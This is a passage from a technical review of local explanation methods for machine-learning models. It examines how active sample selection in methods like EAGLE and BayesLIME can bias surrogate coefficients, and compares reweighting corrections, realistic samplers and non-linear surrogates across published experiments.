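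The supplement also shows narrower 90% credible intervals for EAGLE on one instance each from the German credit and Adult income data. Narrow intervals help a user rank the features, but they don't account for the misspecification that Ahn and colleagues blamed for BayesLIME's poor coverage. MacKay similarly suggested that the main weakness of his information-gain criteria for selecting data might be that they all assume the model is correct.

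*Stable and Uncertainty-Aware Local Post-hoc Explanations Using Active Learning* (2025), an earlier version of the work, concludes that EAGLE's explanations are more faithful to the black box, but its evidence again consists of stability measures. It also tests two selection scores, expected information gain and BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), which selects points where plausible surrogates disagree most. In theory the two are identical, because an answer provides as much information about the coefficients as the coefficients provide about the answer. But on a measure of how strongly explanations react to small changes in the input, where lower is better, expected information gain scored 1.68 and BALD scored 0.84. Either the two implementations used different approximations or weights, or the results vary considerably by chance.

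A fidelity test on held-out perturbations, as Han and colleagues recommend, would be simple to add. The experimenters could also choose queries that are informative about the surrogate's predictions. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues argue that selecting data for information about a model's parameters can favour data with little relevance to its predictions, and they propose measuring information about the predictions instead. This objection is weaker for local explanations, because the user wants to know the coefficients. But fidelity depends on predictions, so a score based on predictions near the instance would be closer to what a fidelity test measures. *SCoPE* (Chugh, 2026), a conference poster from July, has since proposed using predictive information to choose samples for local explanations.

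## How selecting samples can change the explanation

EAGLE's score favours samples about 1.5 units from the toy instance and rarely selects any close to it. If the black box is linear, this does not change the explanation, because any samples that vary in every direction give the same coefficients. If the black box is curved, a straight line fitted to the selected samples can have a different slope from one fitted to random samples, and querying more samples chosen the same way will not remove the difference.

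### Why the shape of the black box matters

Let $\beta^*$ be the explanation target for random samples from some reference neighbourhood, and let $m(z)=f(z)-z^{\top}\beta^*$ be the misfit that remains at each point. Substituting this into the weighted least-squares formula gives

$$\hat\beta=\beta^*+(Z^{\top}WZ)^{-1}Z^{\top}Wm$$

where $m$ is now the column of misfits at the samples. For a linear black box the misfits are all zero, so the second term vanishes wherever the samples lie, and selection affects only precision. For a curved one, the misfits balance out over the reference neighbourhood, because least squares chooses $\beta^*$ to make them do so. They need not balance out over a selected set.

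With random draws from $N(0,I)$ and the default kernel, the toy surrogate converges to $0.094+0.14u_1$. At $u_1=1.5$ this line is 0.20 below the black box, and at $u_1=-1.5$ it is 0.12 below. A program that queries only those two points, with equal weights, fits a steeper line with a slope of 0.17. (The toy figures in this section are the author's own calculations.)

To estimate the effect of $u_2$ as well, a program could divide its queries equally among the four points $(\pm1.5,0)$ and $(0,\pm1.5)$. This design raises D-efficiency as fast as possible. Rotating the points by 45 degrees, to $(\pm1.06,\pm1.06)$, gives a design with the same D-efficiency. The table shows the 95% intervals that BayesLIME's formulas would give for the coefficient of $u_1$.

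| Queries | Points on the axes | Points on the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.142 to 0.182 | 0.126 to 0.138 |
| 500 | 0.157 to 0.174 | 0.134 to 0.136 |
| 2,000 | 0.161 to 0.170 | 0.135 to 0.136 |

No interval in either column contains 0.140, the target for random samples, and the intervals in one column never overlap those in the other. The intervals on the right are especially narrow because the diagonal points have only two values of $u_1$. A line fits the outputs at those two values exactly, so the surrogate appears to have no misfit.

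EAGLE would probably select points all around the ring, which would give a slope of 0.15. The slope shifts only slightly, but the intercept moves too, because the program no longer samples the flat region around the instance. Over the reference neighbourhood, the line from random samples has an $R^2$ of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for the line from the four points on the axes. Most of that loss comes from the intercept. Selection can therefore reduce local fidelity even when the coefficients look reasonable.

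### Weights that undo the selection

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) studies this problem for active learning in general. The goal is to find the model with the lowest average loss over a pool of $N$ points, but the learner gets labels for only $M$ of them and chooses which ones. The average loss over the chosen points is then a biased estimate of the average over the pool.

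Their remedy is to multiply the loss at the $m$-th query by

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the program chose that candidate from those still left. Suppose a program buys 100 answers from a pool of 1,000. If its first choice had five times the average probability, the loss there gets a weight of 0.28. If it had half the average probability, the weight is 1.9. Under uniform sampling every weight is 1, and the weights also become 1 once the program has queried the whole pool. Plain inverse-probability weights would not be enough, because the program cannot choose the same candidate twice. A local explainer would multiply $v_m$ by the usual kernel weight.

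The correction works only if every remaining candidate has some chance of being selected. A rule that always picks the highest-scoring candidate breaks this condition, and no weighting can then recover the loss at points the rule never chooses. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either turning the scores into probabilities, as BayesLIME does, or choosing at random some of the time and following the score otherwise.

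Either repair can greatly reduce precision. In the toy example, suppose a program makes 90% of its choices from the third of candidates with EAGLE scores within 10% of the maximum, and 10% from the whole pool. The few queries outside the favoured region get weights of about 10, so 500 queries have an effective sample size of about 74. If half the choices come from the whole pool, the effective size is about 333. With two features, the best possible selection saves only about a third of the queries, so correcting the bias can require more extra queries than the selection saved.

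The correction can also reduce variance if the program tends to choose points where the loss is high. If the probabilities were exactly proportional to the loss, the weighted estimate would equal the pool average after any number of queries. EAGLE's score isn't designed for this, since it doesn't depend on how badly the surrogate fits.

In a test with linear regression on nonlinear data, the corrected weights gave a nearly optimal line from a few points. In tests with Bayesian neural networks on images of digits, the weights removed the bias but made the trained network slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which makes a model look better on its training data than it is. Active learning tends to select hard examples, which makes the model look worse, so the two biases partly cancel.

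They advise correcting when the model is too simple to fit the data and overfitting is small. A linear surrogate with a few features and hundreds of queries fits that description. The case for correcting is weaker for UnRAvEL's Gaussian process, which is flexible enough to fit its samples, and for a linear surrogate with almost as many coefficients as queries.

### Choosing experiments with a wrong model

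Statisticians have known about this problem in experimental design since at least 1959, when George Box and Norman Draper studied designs for models that are only approximately right. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) examines it for designs that maximise expected information gain. For a linear model, the score these designs use is the same as EAGLE's without the kernel weight.

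In their simulations, the true function was a quadratic with noise, and the learner had to predict it at points drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. They ran 1,000 experiments of 100 queries each. When the learner fitted a quadratic or a cubic, information-based selection reduced the prediction error faster than random sampling, though both reached the same final error. When the learner fitted a straight line, information-based selection led to worse predictions than random sampling.

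The same kind of points caused more excess error when the line left out more curvature. The score, like EAGLE's, doesn't use the answers, so the function's curvature didn't affect the kind of points it chose. Sloman and colleagues found similar effects in simulated choices between gambles, where the models were nonlinear.

Multiplying the model's assumed noise by ten removed almost all of the excess error. The error measure penalised confident wrong predictions, so a model with less confident predictions scored better. This helps explanations less, because changing the assumed noise on a fixed set of samples doesn't change the coefficients of an unpenalised linear fit. The user would get the same shifted slope, with a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

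Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, separate the sources of error. Let $\bar f$ be the best model of the assumed form for the test distribution, and $\hat f$ the model that the learner fits. The average squared error is then

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\bar f-f)^2\bigr]+\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\bigr]+2\,\mathbb E\bigl[(\bar f-f)(\hat f-\bar f)\bigr]$$

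The first term is misfit, which no choice of samples can remove. The second is the error in finding the best model. The third is positive when these two errors reinforce each other and negative when they offset each other. For a linear surrogate under squared loss, the third term is zero, so any shift away from the best line adds to the error. In the toy example, using the four points on the axes raises the mean squared error from 0.0044 to 0.0078.

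One proposed method multiplies expected information gain by a factor that falls when a new query would make the selected samples less like the test distribution. The user has to specify that distribution, which for a local explanation is the neighbourhood. In an experiment that fitted a straight line to noisy data from $1+2x-0.5x^2$, the combined score led to better predictions than either information gain or random sampling alone.

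A further version, which also looks for queries where the second and third terms might offset each other, did best in all three test problems. In two of them its samples resembled the test distribution least, so representativeness isn't the only thing that matters. The theoretical case for this version is less convincing than the results, because the rule uses only the size of the gap between two models, and whether errors offset each other depends on their signs.

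Other papers change the objective. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that information gain can favour designs that look informative under the assumed model but turn out not to be. It scores each design by its worst case over a limited set of alternatives to that model. The set must be limited because, if any alternative were allowed, the worst case could make every answer uninformative. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) deals with outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, and notes that some parameter values can still capture aspects of the true process better than others. For the toy classifier, the better slope depends on where it has to fit.

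### Leverage scores for Shapley values

Selection need not change the target if the probability of each sample is known and used to reweight it. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) applies this idea to KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression. Each perturbation keeps a subset of the features and replaces the rest with baseline values. With $d$ features there are $2^d-2$ subsets other than the empty and full ones, and a weighted regression on all of them gives the exact Shapley values. That usually requires too many queries, so KernelSHAP samples some of the subsets.

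Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, chooses them by leverage score. For a matrix $X$ that contains every row of the regression, the leverage of row $x$ is

$$\ell(x)=x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x$$

with a generalised inverse if needed. A row has high leverage if few other rows provide the same information. With the kernel weights included in the rows, this has the same form as EAGLE's score. The difference is that EAGLE compares a candidate with the queries made so far, whereas leverage compares it with the whole population.

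Calculating a score for all $2^d-2$ rows would normally be impossible, but here a subset with $s$ features has leverage $1/\binom ds$, so the subsets of each size have a total leverage of 1. A program can therefore pick a size uniformly at random from 1 to $d-1$, then a random subset of that size. With ten features, each size gets 11% of the samples. KernelSHAP's usual rule puts 20% each on subsets with one and nine features, but only 7% on those with five.

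Leverage SHAP also queries each subset's complement, avoids repeats, and divides each sample's regression weight by its probability of selection. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, a number of queries of order

$$d\log(d/\delta)+\frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

is enough to bring the regression's squared error within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Unlike EAGLE's error bound, this doesn't assume that the black box is linear. It also implies a bound on the error of the Shapley values $\phi$ themselves:

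$$\lVert\tilde\phi-\phi\rVert^2\le\varepsilon\gamma\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

Here $\gamma$ is the ratio of what the linear model leaves unexplained to what it explains. A poor fit makes the estimate noisier, but more queries still bring it closer to the right values.

Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on eight datasets with tree-based models, for which a specialised algorithm can calculate exact Shapley values. They compared it with the SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP, which also pairs subsets and avoids repeats. Leverage SHAP's error was about half as large on average. With ten queries per feature, its mean relative squared error was 0.0042, compared with 0.0104 for KernelSHAP, on the Adult income data, and 0.0139, compared with 0.0231, on Communities, the dataset with the largest errors. The two methods tied on the iris data, where the budget covered every subset.

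The experiments used a version that fixes the number of subsets of each size, so the proof doesn't strictly cover that version, but Musco and Witter believe the guarantee still holds. They also note that later work has established guarantees for KernelSHAP, so leverage sampling is no longer the only method with provable accuracy.

The same approach would suit a pool of LIME perturbations, since calculating leverage requires no queries. For a large pool from $N(0,I)$ in the toy example, a candidate at the instance would have 0.63 times the average chance of selection, one 1.5 units away 1.2 times, and one 3.7 units away 0.04 times. This preference is milder than EAGLE's and never excludes the points near the instance. With reweighting, the slope would still converge to 0.14.

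### Bias, or a different question?

So far we have treated 0.14 as the right answer, but someone who wants to understand the decision boundary may not need it. Local Surrogate's coefficient of 0.49 comes from samples drawn from a ball of radius 0.3 around the nearest boundary point. Reweighting those samples to recover 0.14 would defeat the method's purpose of describing the model near the boundary.

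Han and colleagues make the best argument for this view. In their framework, the user chooses the neighbourhood, the loss function, the class of simple models and how perturbations combine with the input. Two methods based on different choices can disagree without either being wrong.

In their experiments, the choice of neighbourhood changed which explanation methods did best. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on life-expectancy data, then changed the features that each explanation ranked as least important. If an explanation is good, changing these features should hardly affect the prediction. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and other methods that use masking or scaling did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best.

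Even a linear black box has more than one correct set of coefficients in this framework. If $f(x)=w^{\top}x$, methods that add noise to the input recover each weight $w_j$, while masking methods recover $w_j x_j$, the weight times the input value. Changing the samples therefore leaves the explanation of a linear function unchanged only if the features are coded the same way.

There is also no reason to treat LIME's own neighbourhood as the correct one. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (Rahnama and Boström, 2019) compared LIME's perturbations of 717 newsgroup posts with similar posts in the training data. With 20 or more neighbours per post, a statistical test found that the two sets differed in distribution for every post.

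The argument works for Local Surrogate because a user can describe its neighbourhood without listing the queries, but it is much less convincing for EAGLE. EAGLE's effective neighbourhood depends on the candidate pool, the batch size and the earlier queries, and the two four-point designs show that equally good scores can lead to different slopes. Users did not ask for the slope over whichever points happened to be informative. Chugh and colleagues also describe selection as a way to estimate a true importance vector sooner, and by that standard a shift caused by selection is an error.

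### Which methods correct for selection

None of the methods described so far that select queries for uncertainty or information reweights them to recover a stated neighbourhood.

| Method | How it places samples | Correction for selection |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, BayLIME | Random draws | Not needed |
| GLIME-Binomial | Kernel moved into the sampling distribution | Yes: dropping the kernel weights keeps LIME's target |
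| Other GLIME variants | Random noise of a chosen shape | None: the noise defines a new target |
| Local Surrogate | Random draws around a boundary point | None: the ball defines a new target |
| US-LIME | Filter for ambiguity and closeness | None described |
| ABLE | Attacks across the boundary and back | None |
| BayesLIME | Draws from a pool with known probabilities | None, but possible |
| UnRAvEL | Highest score in the search box | None |
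| EAGLE | Highest-scoring candidates in each pool | None |

Active learning papers often neglect this bias. Farquhar and colleagues checked 15 highly cited papers that used active learning to train neural networks on images, and only two mentioned the bias.

BayesLIME would be the easiest to change because its program already calculates a selection probability for every candidate. It could divide each query's weight by that probability without querying the black box again. EAGLE and UnRAvEL would first have to select samples partly at random. Sloman and colleagues likewise suggest adding some exploratory queries to an adaptive design.

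A program that has the probabilities could also fit the surrogate twice, with and without the correction, and report both sets of coefficients. A difference larger than sampling error would indicate that the black box is curved and that the explanation depends on which points the program selected. In the toy example, a user who saw slopes of 0.17 and 0.14 would know that the narrow interval around 0.17 applies only to the selected points.

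## Unrealistic samples and curved boundaries

Reweighting can restore a stated neighbourhood, but it doesn't make the inputs there realistic or help a linear model fit a curved boundary. Balancing proximity against uncertainty doesn't solve either problem.

### Inputs that resemble no real case

*Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) describes a hypothetical 24-year-old with a high-school education whose loan application a bank's model rejects. LIME's explanation gives education a weight of 0.9 and age 0.3. But LIME changes each feature independently, so its samples include 24-year-olds with doctorates. The model's training data probably included almost no such applicants, so its predictions for them reveal little about its predictions for ordinary applicants.

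Independent sampling can produce many such inputs. Suppose the two toy features have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data and the instance is an average case. In about a third of LIME's draws from $N(0,I)$, the gap between $u_1$ and $u_2$ is more than three times its standard deviation in the data. Only 0.3% of real rows have a gap that large. (The toy figures in this section are the author's own calculations.)

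A score that rewards unexplored directions can make this worse. After a first query at (1.06, 1.06), a realistic combination, EAGLE's score is highest at (1.06, −1.06) and its mirror image, because the lack of data in that direction raises the score. Only about two real rows in a million have so large a gap between the two values.

Models can behave differently on unrealistic samples than on real inputs, which weakens audits based on perturbations. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito et al., 2020) therefore draws LIME's samples from a generative network.

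### Measuring the shift

Rahnama and Boström found that LIME's perturbed newsgroup posts differ from similar training posts. They also compared the model's outputs on the two sets, and they call a difference in the outputs label shift. The model was a support vector machine that separates posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. With two neighbours per post, the test detected label shift for 33% of the 717 posts. With 20 neighbours it detected label shift for 72%, and with 100 for all but one.

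They repeated both tests on 188 ImageNet photographs, using random training images from the predicted class instead of nearest neighbours. The inputs and outputs differed for every photograph, even with the smallest sample size, 50. In some cases, fidelity was lower when the shift was larger.

These tests show that a difference exists, but not that it is harmful. Larger samples let a test detect smaller differences, so the rejection rate would rise even if the shift were slight. The measured discrepancy for the posts grows from 0.4 with two neighbours to 87 with 500, which suggests that it scales with sample size rather than measuring the size of the shift. Any set of small variations on one post will also differ from a set of separate posts, however plausible each variation is.

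### Sampling along a causal graph

CALIME, the method of Cinquini and Guidotti, generates samples in which related features change together:

1. Run a causal discovery algorithm on a reference dataset to produce a graph of which features influence which others.
2. Fit a probability distribution to each feature that has no cause in the graph, and train a regression model to predict each remaining feature from its causes.
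3. For each sample, choose some of the features without causes at random and draw new values for them. Then use the regression models to update the features that depend on them.
4. Weight the samples with LIME's kernel, query the black box, and fit a sparse linear surrogate.

If the graph says that age influences education, education can change only when age does.

Cinquini and Guidotti explained random forests and neural networks trained on tabular data. The table compares CALIME with LIME and F-LIME, the generative method of Saito et al. Distance is the average distance from a sample to the nearest real row, and $R^2$ is the surrogate's fidelity on the method's own samples.

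| Dataset | LIME distance | F-LIME distance | CALIME distance | LIME $R^2$ | F-LIME $R^2$ | CALIME $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.188 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.657 | 0.643 | 0.661 |
| Red wine | 0.234 | 0.213 | 0.092 | 0.489 | 0.625 | 0.683 |
| Image segments | 0.608 | 0.553 | 0.487 | 0.398 | 0.446 | 0.453 |
| Breast cancer | 0.340 | 0.338 | 0.298 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.726 |

CALIME's samples are closer to real data in every case, and three outlier detectors flagged fewer of them. But its $R^2$ is less than 0.02 above F-LIME's on three of the four datasets, so the causal graph adds little fidelity over another realistic sampler. CALIME's neighbourhood is also more compact than LIME's, which would make a linear fit easier even if the graph were wrong. A comparison with LIME samples of the same spread would separate the effect of the graph from that of compactness.

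The graph may be unreliable. The discovery algorithm assumes that no hidden factor influences two features at once. On the banknote data, it produced a graph in which entropy causes variance, which causes "curtosis". All three are measurements of the same image, so a shared source is more plausible than a causal chain. For breast cancer, the algorithm inferred the relations among 30 features, or 435 possible pairs, from 141 rows.

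CALIME needs a reference dataset, and someone who can only query the black box may have no suitable data. It also handles only continuous features and takes about ten times as long as LIME. The graph and the regression models don't depend on the instance being explained, so a program could build them once and reuse them.

### Sampling from a generative network

*Improving Local Fidelity and Interpretability of LIME* (Yasui and Sato, 2025) replaces only LIME's sampling step, using a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). A CVAE is a neural network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses each training row into a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the row from a draw of those numbers and a condition, such as a class. After training, the decoder can turn new random draws into new rows that roughly preserve the relations among the features.

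CVAE-LIME doesn't need a causal graph, but it does need data to train its network. Cinquini and Guidotti object that generative networks like F-LIME's don't represent dependencies explicitly, so they can't guarantee that the samples respect them. This objection applies to a CVAE too. A network trained on few rows may also miss rare but real combinations of feature values, which matters most when the instance being explained is unusual.

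### What realistic samples cost

Making samples realistic conflicts with making them informative. If two features always move together, realistic samples cannot show which one the black box uses. With a correlation of 0.9 in the toy example, the entry of $V$ for $u_1$ is about three times as large under realistic draws as under independent draws, so the same precision takes about three times as many queries.

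CALIME may have a more severe version of this problem. Its description doesn't include any random error around the regression models' predictions, so a feature with one cause would follow that cause exactly. If the algorithm wrongly concluded that $u_2$ causes $u_1$, with $u_1=0.9u_2$, every sample would lie on that line. A sparse surrogate penalises the total size of its coefficients, and $u_2$ needs a smaller coefficient than $u_1$ to produce the same effect. Unless the program rescaled the features first, the surrogate would therefore give the whole effect to $u_2$, which the black box doesn't use.

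The formula for $V$ still holds however the samples are generated, since it uses only their positions and weights. BayesLIME and EAGLE could therefore choose from a pool of realistic candidates without any change to their scores. But they would tend to choose the most unusual candidates, so the pool would also need a plausibility limit. After many realistic queries in the toy example, a candidate whose features differ by three standard deviations has more than five times the EAGLE score of the best candidate whose features match.

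### Splines in place of a straight line

Knab and colleagues note that low fidelity can result from poor samples or from too simple a surrogate. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026) change both the sampling and the surrogate. Their method, HF-LIME, uses the sampling from LEMON, an earlier method with a linear surrogate, but fits multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) to the samples.

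LEMON draws a random direction from the instance and then a distance $r$. For $d$ features and a kernel $K$, the probability of a distance up to $r$ is

$$F(r)=\frac{\int_0^r K(s)\,s^{d-1}\,ds}{\int_0^{r_{\max}}K(s)\,s^{d-1}\,ds}$$

If $K$ is constant, the samples fill the ball uniformly. The experiments instead use LIME's bell-shaped kernel, cut off at a radius that contains 99.9% of the samples, so the sampling closely resembles GLIME-Gauss. Shrestha and colleagues write that their method localises the decision boundary, but it doesn't search for one. At a kernel width of 0.3, the ball around the toy instance has a radius of 1.1 and doesn't reach the boundary at 1.5.

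MARS builds its surrogate from hinge functions. The function $(u_1-t)_+$ is zero up to the knot $t$ and then rises in a straight line, and $(t-u_1)_+$ is its mirror image. A stepwise search selects the knots and features, and can multiply hinges to represent interactions. The toy classifier needs only one hinge. The surrogate

$$g(u)=0.05+0.4\,(u_1-0.4)_+$$

stays within 0.05 of the black box for all $u_1$ between −2 and 2.5, and correctly leaves out $u_2$.

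This surrogate is harder to turn into an explanation. HF-LIME uses each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and aggregates these by feature. That would give $u_1$ an importance of 0.4, although the hinge is inactive at the instance, where the black box's slope is 0.09. If the aggregation is a plain sum, it can also cancel real effects. For example, a straight line of slope $b$, written as two mirrored hinges, has coefficients $b$ and $-b$, which sum to zero. Using the surrogate's slope at the instance instead would avoid the cancellation, but that slope is zero for the toy surrogate.

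### Trees and neural trees

Other methods replace the line with a decision tree, which splits the neighbourhood into boxes and predicts a constant in each. *Tilia* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-validation to choose a depth between 2 and 10. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 boxes, which is too many for anyone to read as an explanation, although the paper calls its trees shallow.

Tilia therefore reports feature importances instead of the tree. A feature's importance measures how much its splits reduce the error, so it is never negative. To add a direction, Tilia leaves the scores positive for the predicted class and makes them negative for the other classes. The sign then depends only on the class, whereas the sign of a LIME coefficient shows whether raising the feature raises the prediction.

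*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) converts an ordinary decision tree into an equivalent neural network. It replaces each hard split with the smooth function $\tanh(\gamma u)$, where $u$ is the distance past the split and $\gamma$ sets its sharpness, and then adjusts all the splits together to reduce the weighted squared error. The resulting surrogate has a gradient everywhere, so it can provide a signed slope at the instance, whereas an ordinary tree's slope is zero except at the jumps.

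They tested their method, NDT-LIME, on neural networks with four hidden layers. The table shows the $R^2$ for each surrogate.

| Dataset | Linear | Tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
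| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree did best on seven datasets. The linear surrogate did best on Ames housing, which has 80 features, and also did better than the ordinary tree on diabetes. A more flexible surrogate has no advantage where the black box is nearly linear, because a tree has to approximate a slope with many small steps. The flexibility also made repeated explanations less consistent on the digits data, where their average cosine similarity was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the linear surrogate.

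### Does the gain come from the samples or the surrogate?

The HF-LIME experiments give a partial answer because LEMON differs from LIME only in its samples. Shrestha and colleagues tested every surrogate on 50,000 fresh points from the same kind of neighbourhood, which is fairer than scoring each method on its own samples. Over five datasets, three types of black box and six kernel widths, LEMON's root mean squared error was 47% lower than LIME's. Replacing the linear surrogate with splines cut the remaining error by 32%, so the change in samples accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total reduction.

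The split depends heavily on the black box. These are averages over the five datasets at LIME's default width, calculated from the published results:

| Black box | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.396 | 0.162 | 0.134 |
| Random forest | 0.299 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| Neural network | 0.569 | 0.253 | 0.241 |

Splines cut LEMON's error by 38% for random forests but only 5% for neural networks. On the breast-cancer network, they raised it from 0.228 to 0.287. LIME's errors also look too high to be a sound baseline. A surrogate that always predicted a probability of 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5, yet LIME averaged 0.569 on the neural networks. Part of the gain credited to the samples may just reflect these high errors. The study includes no test of splines fitted to LIME's samples, so the effect of the surrogate alone is unknown.

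Li and colleagues come closer to a full ablation. They combined five sampling methods with both the original surrogate and a tree, and explained random forests on eight datasets. The tree raised $R^2$ by an average of 0.32 with LIME's samples and 0.35 with those of S-LIME, a variant that adapts the number of samples. The tree improved only 3 of 42 scores with CALIME and DLIME (DLIME takes its samples from clusters of real data). On the diabetes data, CALIME scored 0.94 with its linear surrogate and 0.76 with the tree. They conclude that a more expressive surrogate adds little when the sampling is structured.

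The BayLIME results cast doubt on that conclusion. BayLIME draws its samples as LIME does, so replacing both methods' surrogates with the same tree should give similar scores. For one class of the iris data, the tree scored 1.00 with LIME and 0.52 with BayLIME, the same score as BayLIME's original surrogate. A tree that replaced the Bayesian regression would not have BayLIME's prior, which Li and colleagues suggest limits the benefit. The consistency scores did change, so the program may have calculated only fidelity from the old surrogate. If the same happened with CALIME and DLIME, the experiment doesn't show how their samples interact with the surrogate.

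The comparison in the NDT-LIME paper makes the surrogate look more important than the sampling. Averaged over the eight datasets, $R^2$ was 0.51 for LIME, 0.66 for GLIME, which changes only the sampling, and 0.75 for the neural tree. Without the California housing dataset, though, GLIME and the neural tree were close, at 0.69 and 0.72. Nobody tested the neural tree with GLIME's samples.

These results also depend on how similar the surrogate is to the black box. A random forest is an average of trees, so a tree should imitate it well. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene tested three surrogates with each of five perturbation distributions on network-intrusion data and also found that tree-based surrogates did very well, but three of their four black boxes were built from trees. Flexible surrogates can also memorise the samples they are fitted to, which would inflate fidelity measured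 on those samples. The definitions of fidelity for Tilia and NDT-LIME refer to perturbed samples, but not to samples held back from the fit.

### Uncertainty without a single line

BayesLIME and EAGLE rely on a closed formula for $V$, which requires a surrogate that is linear in its coefficients. MARS meets this condition once it has chosen its knots. If $h(z)$ lists the values of the hinges at $z$, including a 1 for the intercept, and $H$ contains these lists for all the queries so far, EAGLE's score becomes

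$$\pi(z)\,h(z)^{\top}Vh(z),\qquad V=(H^{\top}WH+I)^{-1}$$

This would make the choice of queries depend on the black box's outputs, because they determine the knots. With the toy surrogate above, once the flat level to the left of the knot is well known, the score peaks at $u_1=1.71$, just beyond the decision boundary, whereas the linear version scores both sides of the instance equally. However, the surrogate has no hinge for $u_2$, so the score would no longer favour queries that provide evidence about that feature, even if the search had dropped it by mistake.

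A tree with fixed splits has an even simpler score, $\pi(z)/(1+W_b)$, where $W_b$ is the total weight of the earlier queries in the candidate's box. It is highest in nearby boxes with few samples. Both formulas assume the knots or splits are known, although a few new answers could move them.

To include that uncertainty, a program can fit many surrogates to random resamples of the queries and measure how much the surrogates' predictions differ at each candidate. According to Shrestha and colleagues, the earlier method BMB-LIME fits splines to such resamples and combines them with BayesLIME's approach to uncertainty. With BayesLIME's 49 rounds of selection, 100 resamples per round would require 4,900 fits but no extra queries. For neural trees, some of the disagreement would come from the optimiser's random starting points rather than a lack of data. A Gaussian process, as in UnRAvEL, avoids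 resampling because it can follow curves and still has a closed formula for its predictive variance.

Resampling also can't detect a bend in the boundary that every query has missed. If all the queries return the same class label, the resampled surrogates agree perfectly, so nothing prompts the program to query points beyond the boundary.

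## What the comparative tests show

Most papers in this field test a new method against a few older ones, using their own datasets and settings, so scores are hard to compare across papers. Chugh and colleagues ran the widest comparison of the methods described so far. They tested EAGLE and eight other methods on six datasets, but stability across reruns was the only aspect of quality they compared for all nine.

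### Nine methods on six datasets

For the four tabular datasets, the researchers trained random forests of 100 trees, with test accuracies from 71.5% on German credit to 86.8% on Magic. For images, they explained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits divided into 20 patches, and the pretrained network VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs divided into 50. They explained 50 test instances per dataset several times each, with a limit of 500 queries. They then averaged the Jaccard similarity of the top five features over all pairs of runs.

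The last column of the table gives the time per explanation on COMPAS. The bottom row gives the expected similarity of two random sets of five, assuming 20, 14 and 10 features for the last three tabular datasets. (The chance levels, standard errors and toy figures in this section are the author's own calculations.)

| Method | COMPAS | German credit | Adult income | Magic | MNIST | ImageNet | Seconds |
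|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.704 | 0.11 |
| BayLIME | 0.779 | 0.678 | 0.663 | 0.648 | 0.720 | 0.739 | 0.14 |
| GLIME | 0.635 | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.624 | 0.519 | 0.920 | 0.16 |
| DLIME | 0.409 | 0.121 | 0.155 | 0.352 | – | – | 0.04 |
| Tilia | 0.834 | 0.721 | 0.783 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.24 |
| US-LIME | 0.525 | 0.400 | 0.419 | 0.587 | 0.749 | 0.760 | 1.7 |
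| BayesLIME | 0.770 | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.617 | 0.765 | 0.755 | 14.6 |
| EAGLE | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.785 | 0.861 | 0.825 | 8.2 |
| UnRAvEL | 0.501 | 0.332 | 0.276 | 0.427 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 102 |
| Chance | – | 0.155 | 0.232 | 0.350 | 0.155 | 0.058 | – |

EAGLE scored highest on four of the six datasets. Tilia, which fits a decision tree, scored highest on COMPAS, and GLIME scored highest on ImageNet.

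With only 50 instances, some of these gaps could be due to chance. Tilia's lead over EAGLE on COMPAS is 1.6 standard errors, and EAGLE's lead over Tilia on Adult income is about 1.7, but GLIME's lead on ImageNet is about five. EAGLE beat plain LIME by at least 0.12 on five datasets, but by only 0.03 on COMPAS, which is within sampling error. The standard errors are calculated as if each method explained a separate sample of instances. If every method explained the same 50, a paired comparison would be more precise, but it would need the individual scores.

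The table probably contains a copying error. On Magic, LIME and Tilia have the same mean and standard deviation (0.092) to three decimals, and they also have the same mean on MNIST. Scores from a linear model and a tree are unlikely to match that closely, so Tilia's true scores there may differ.

### Running time

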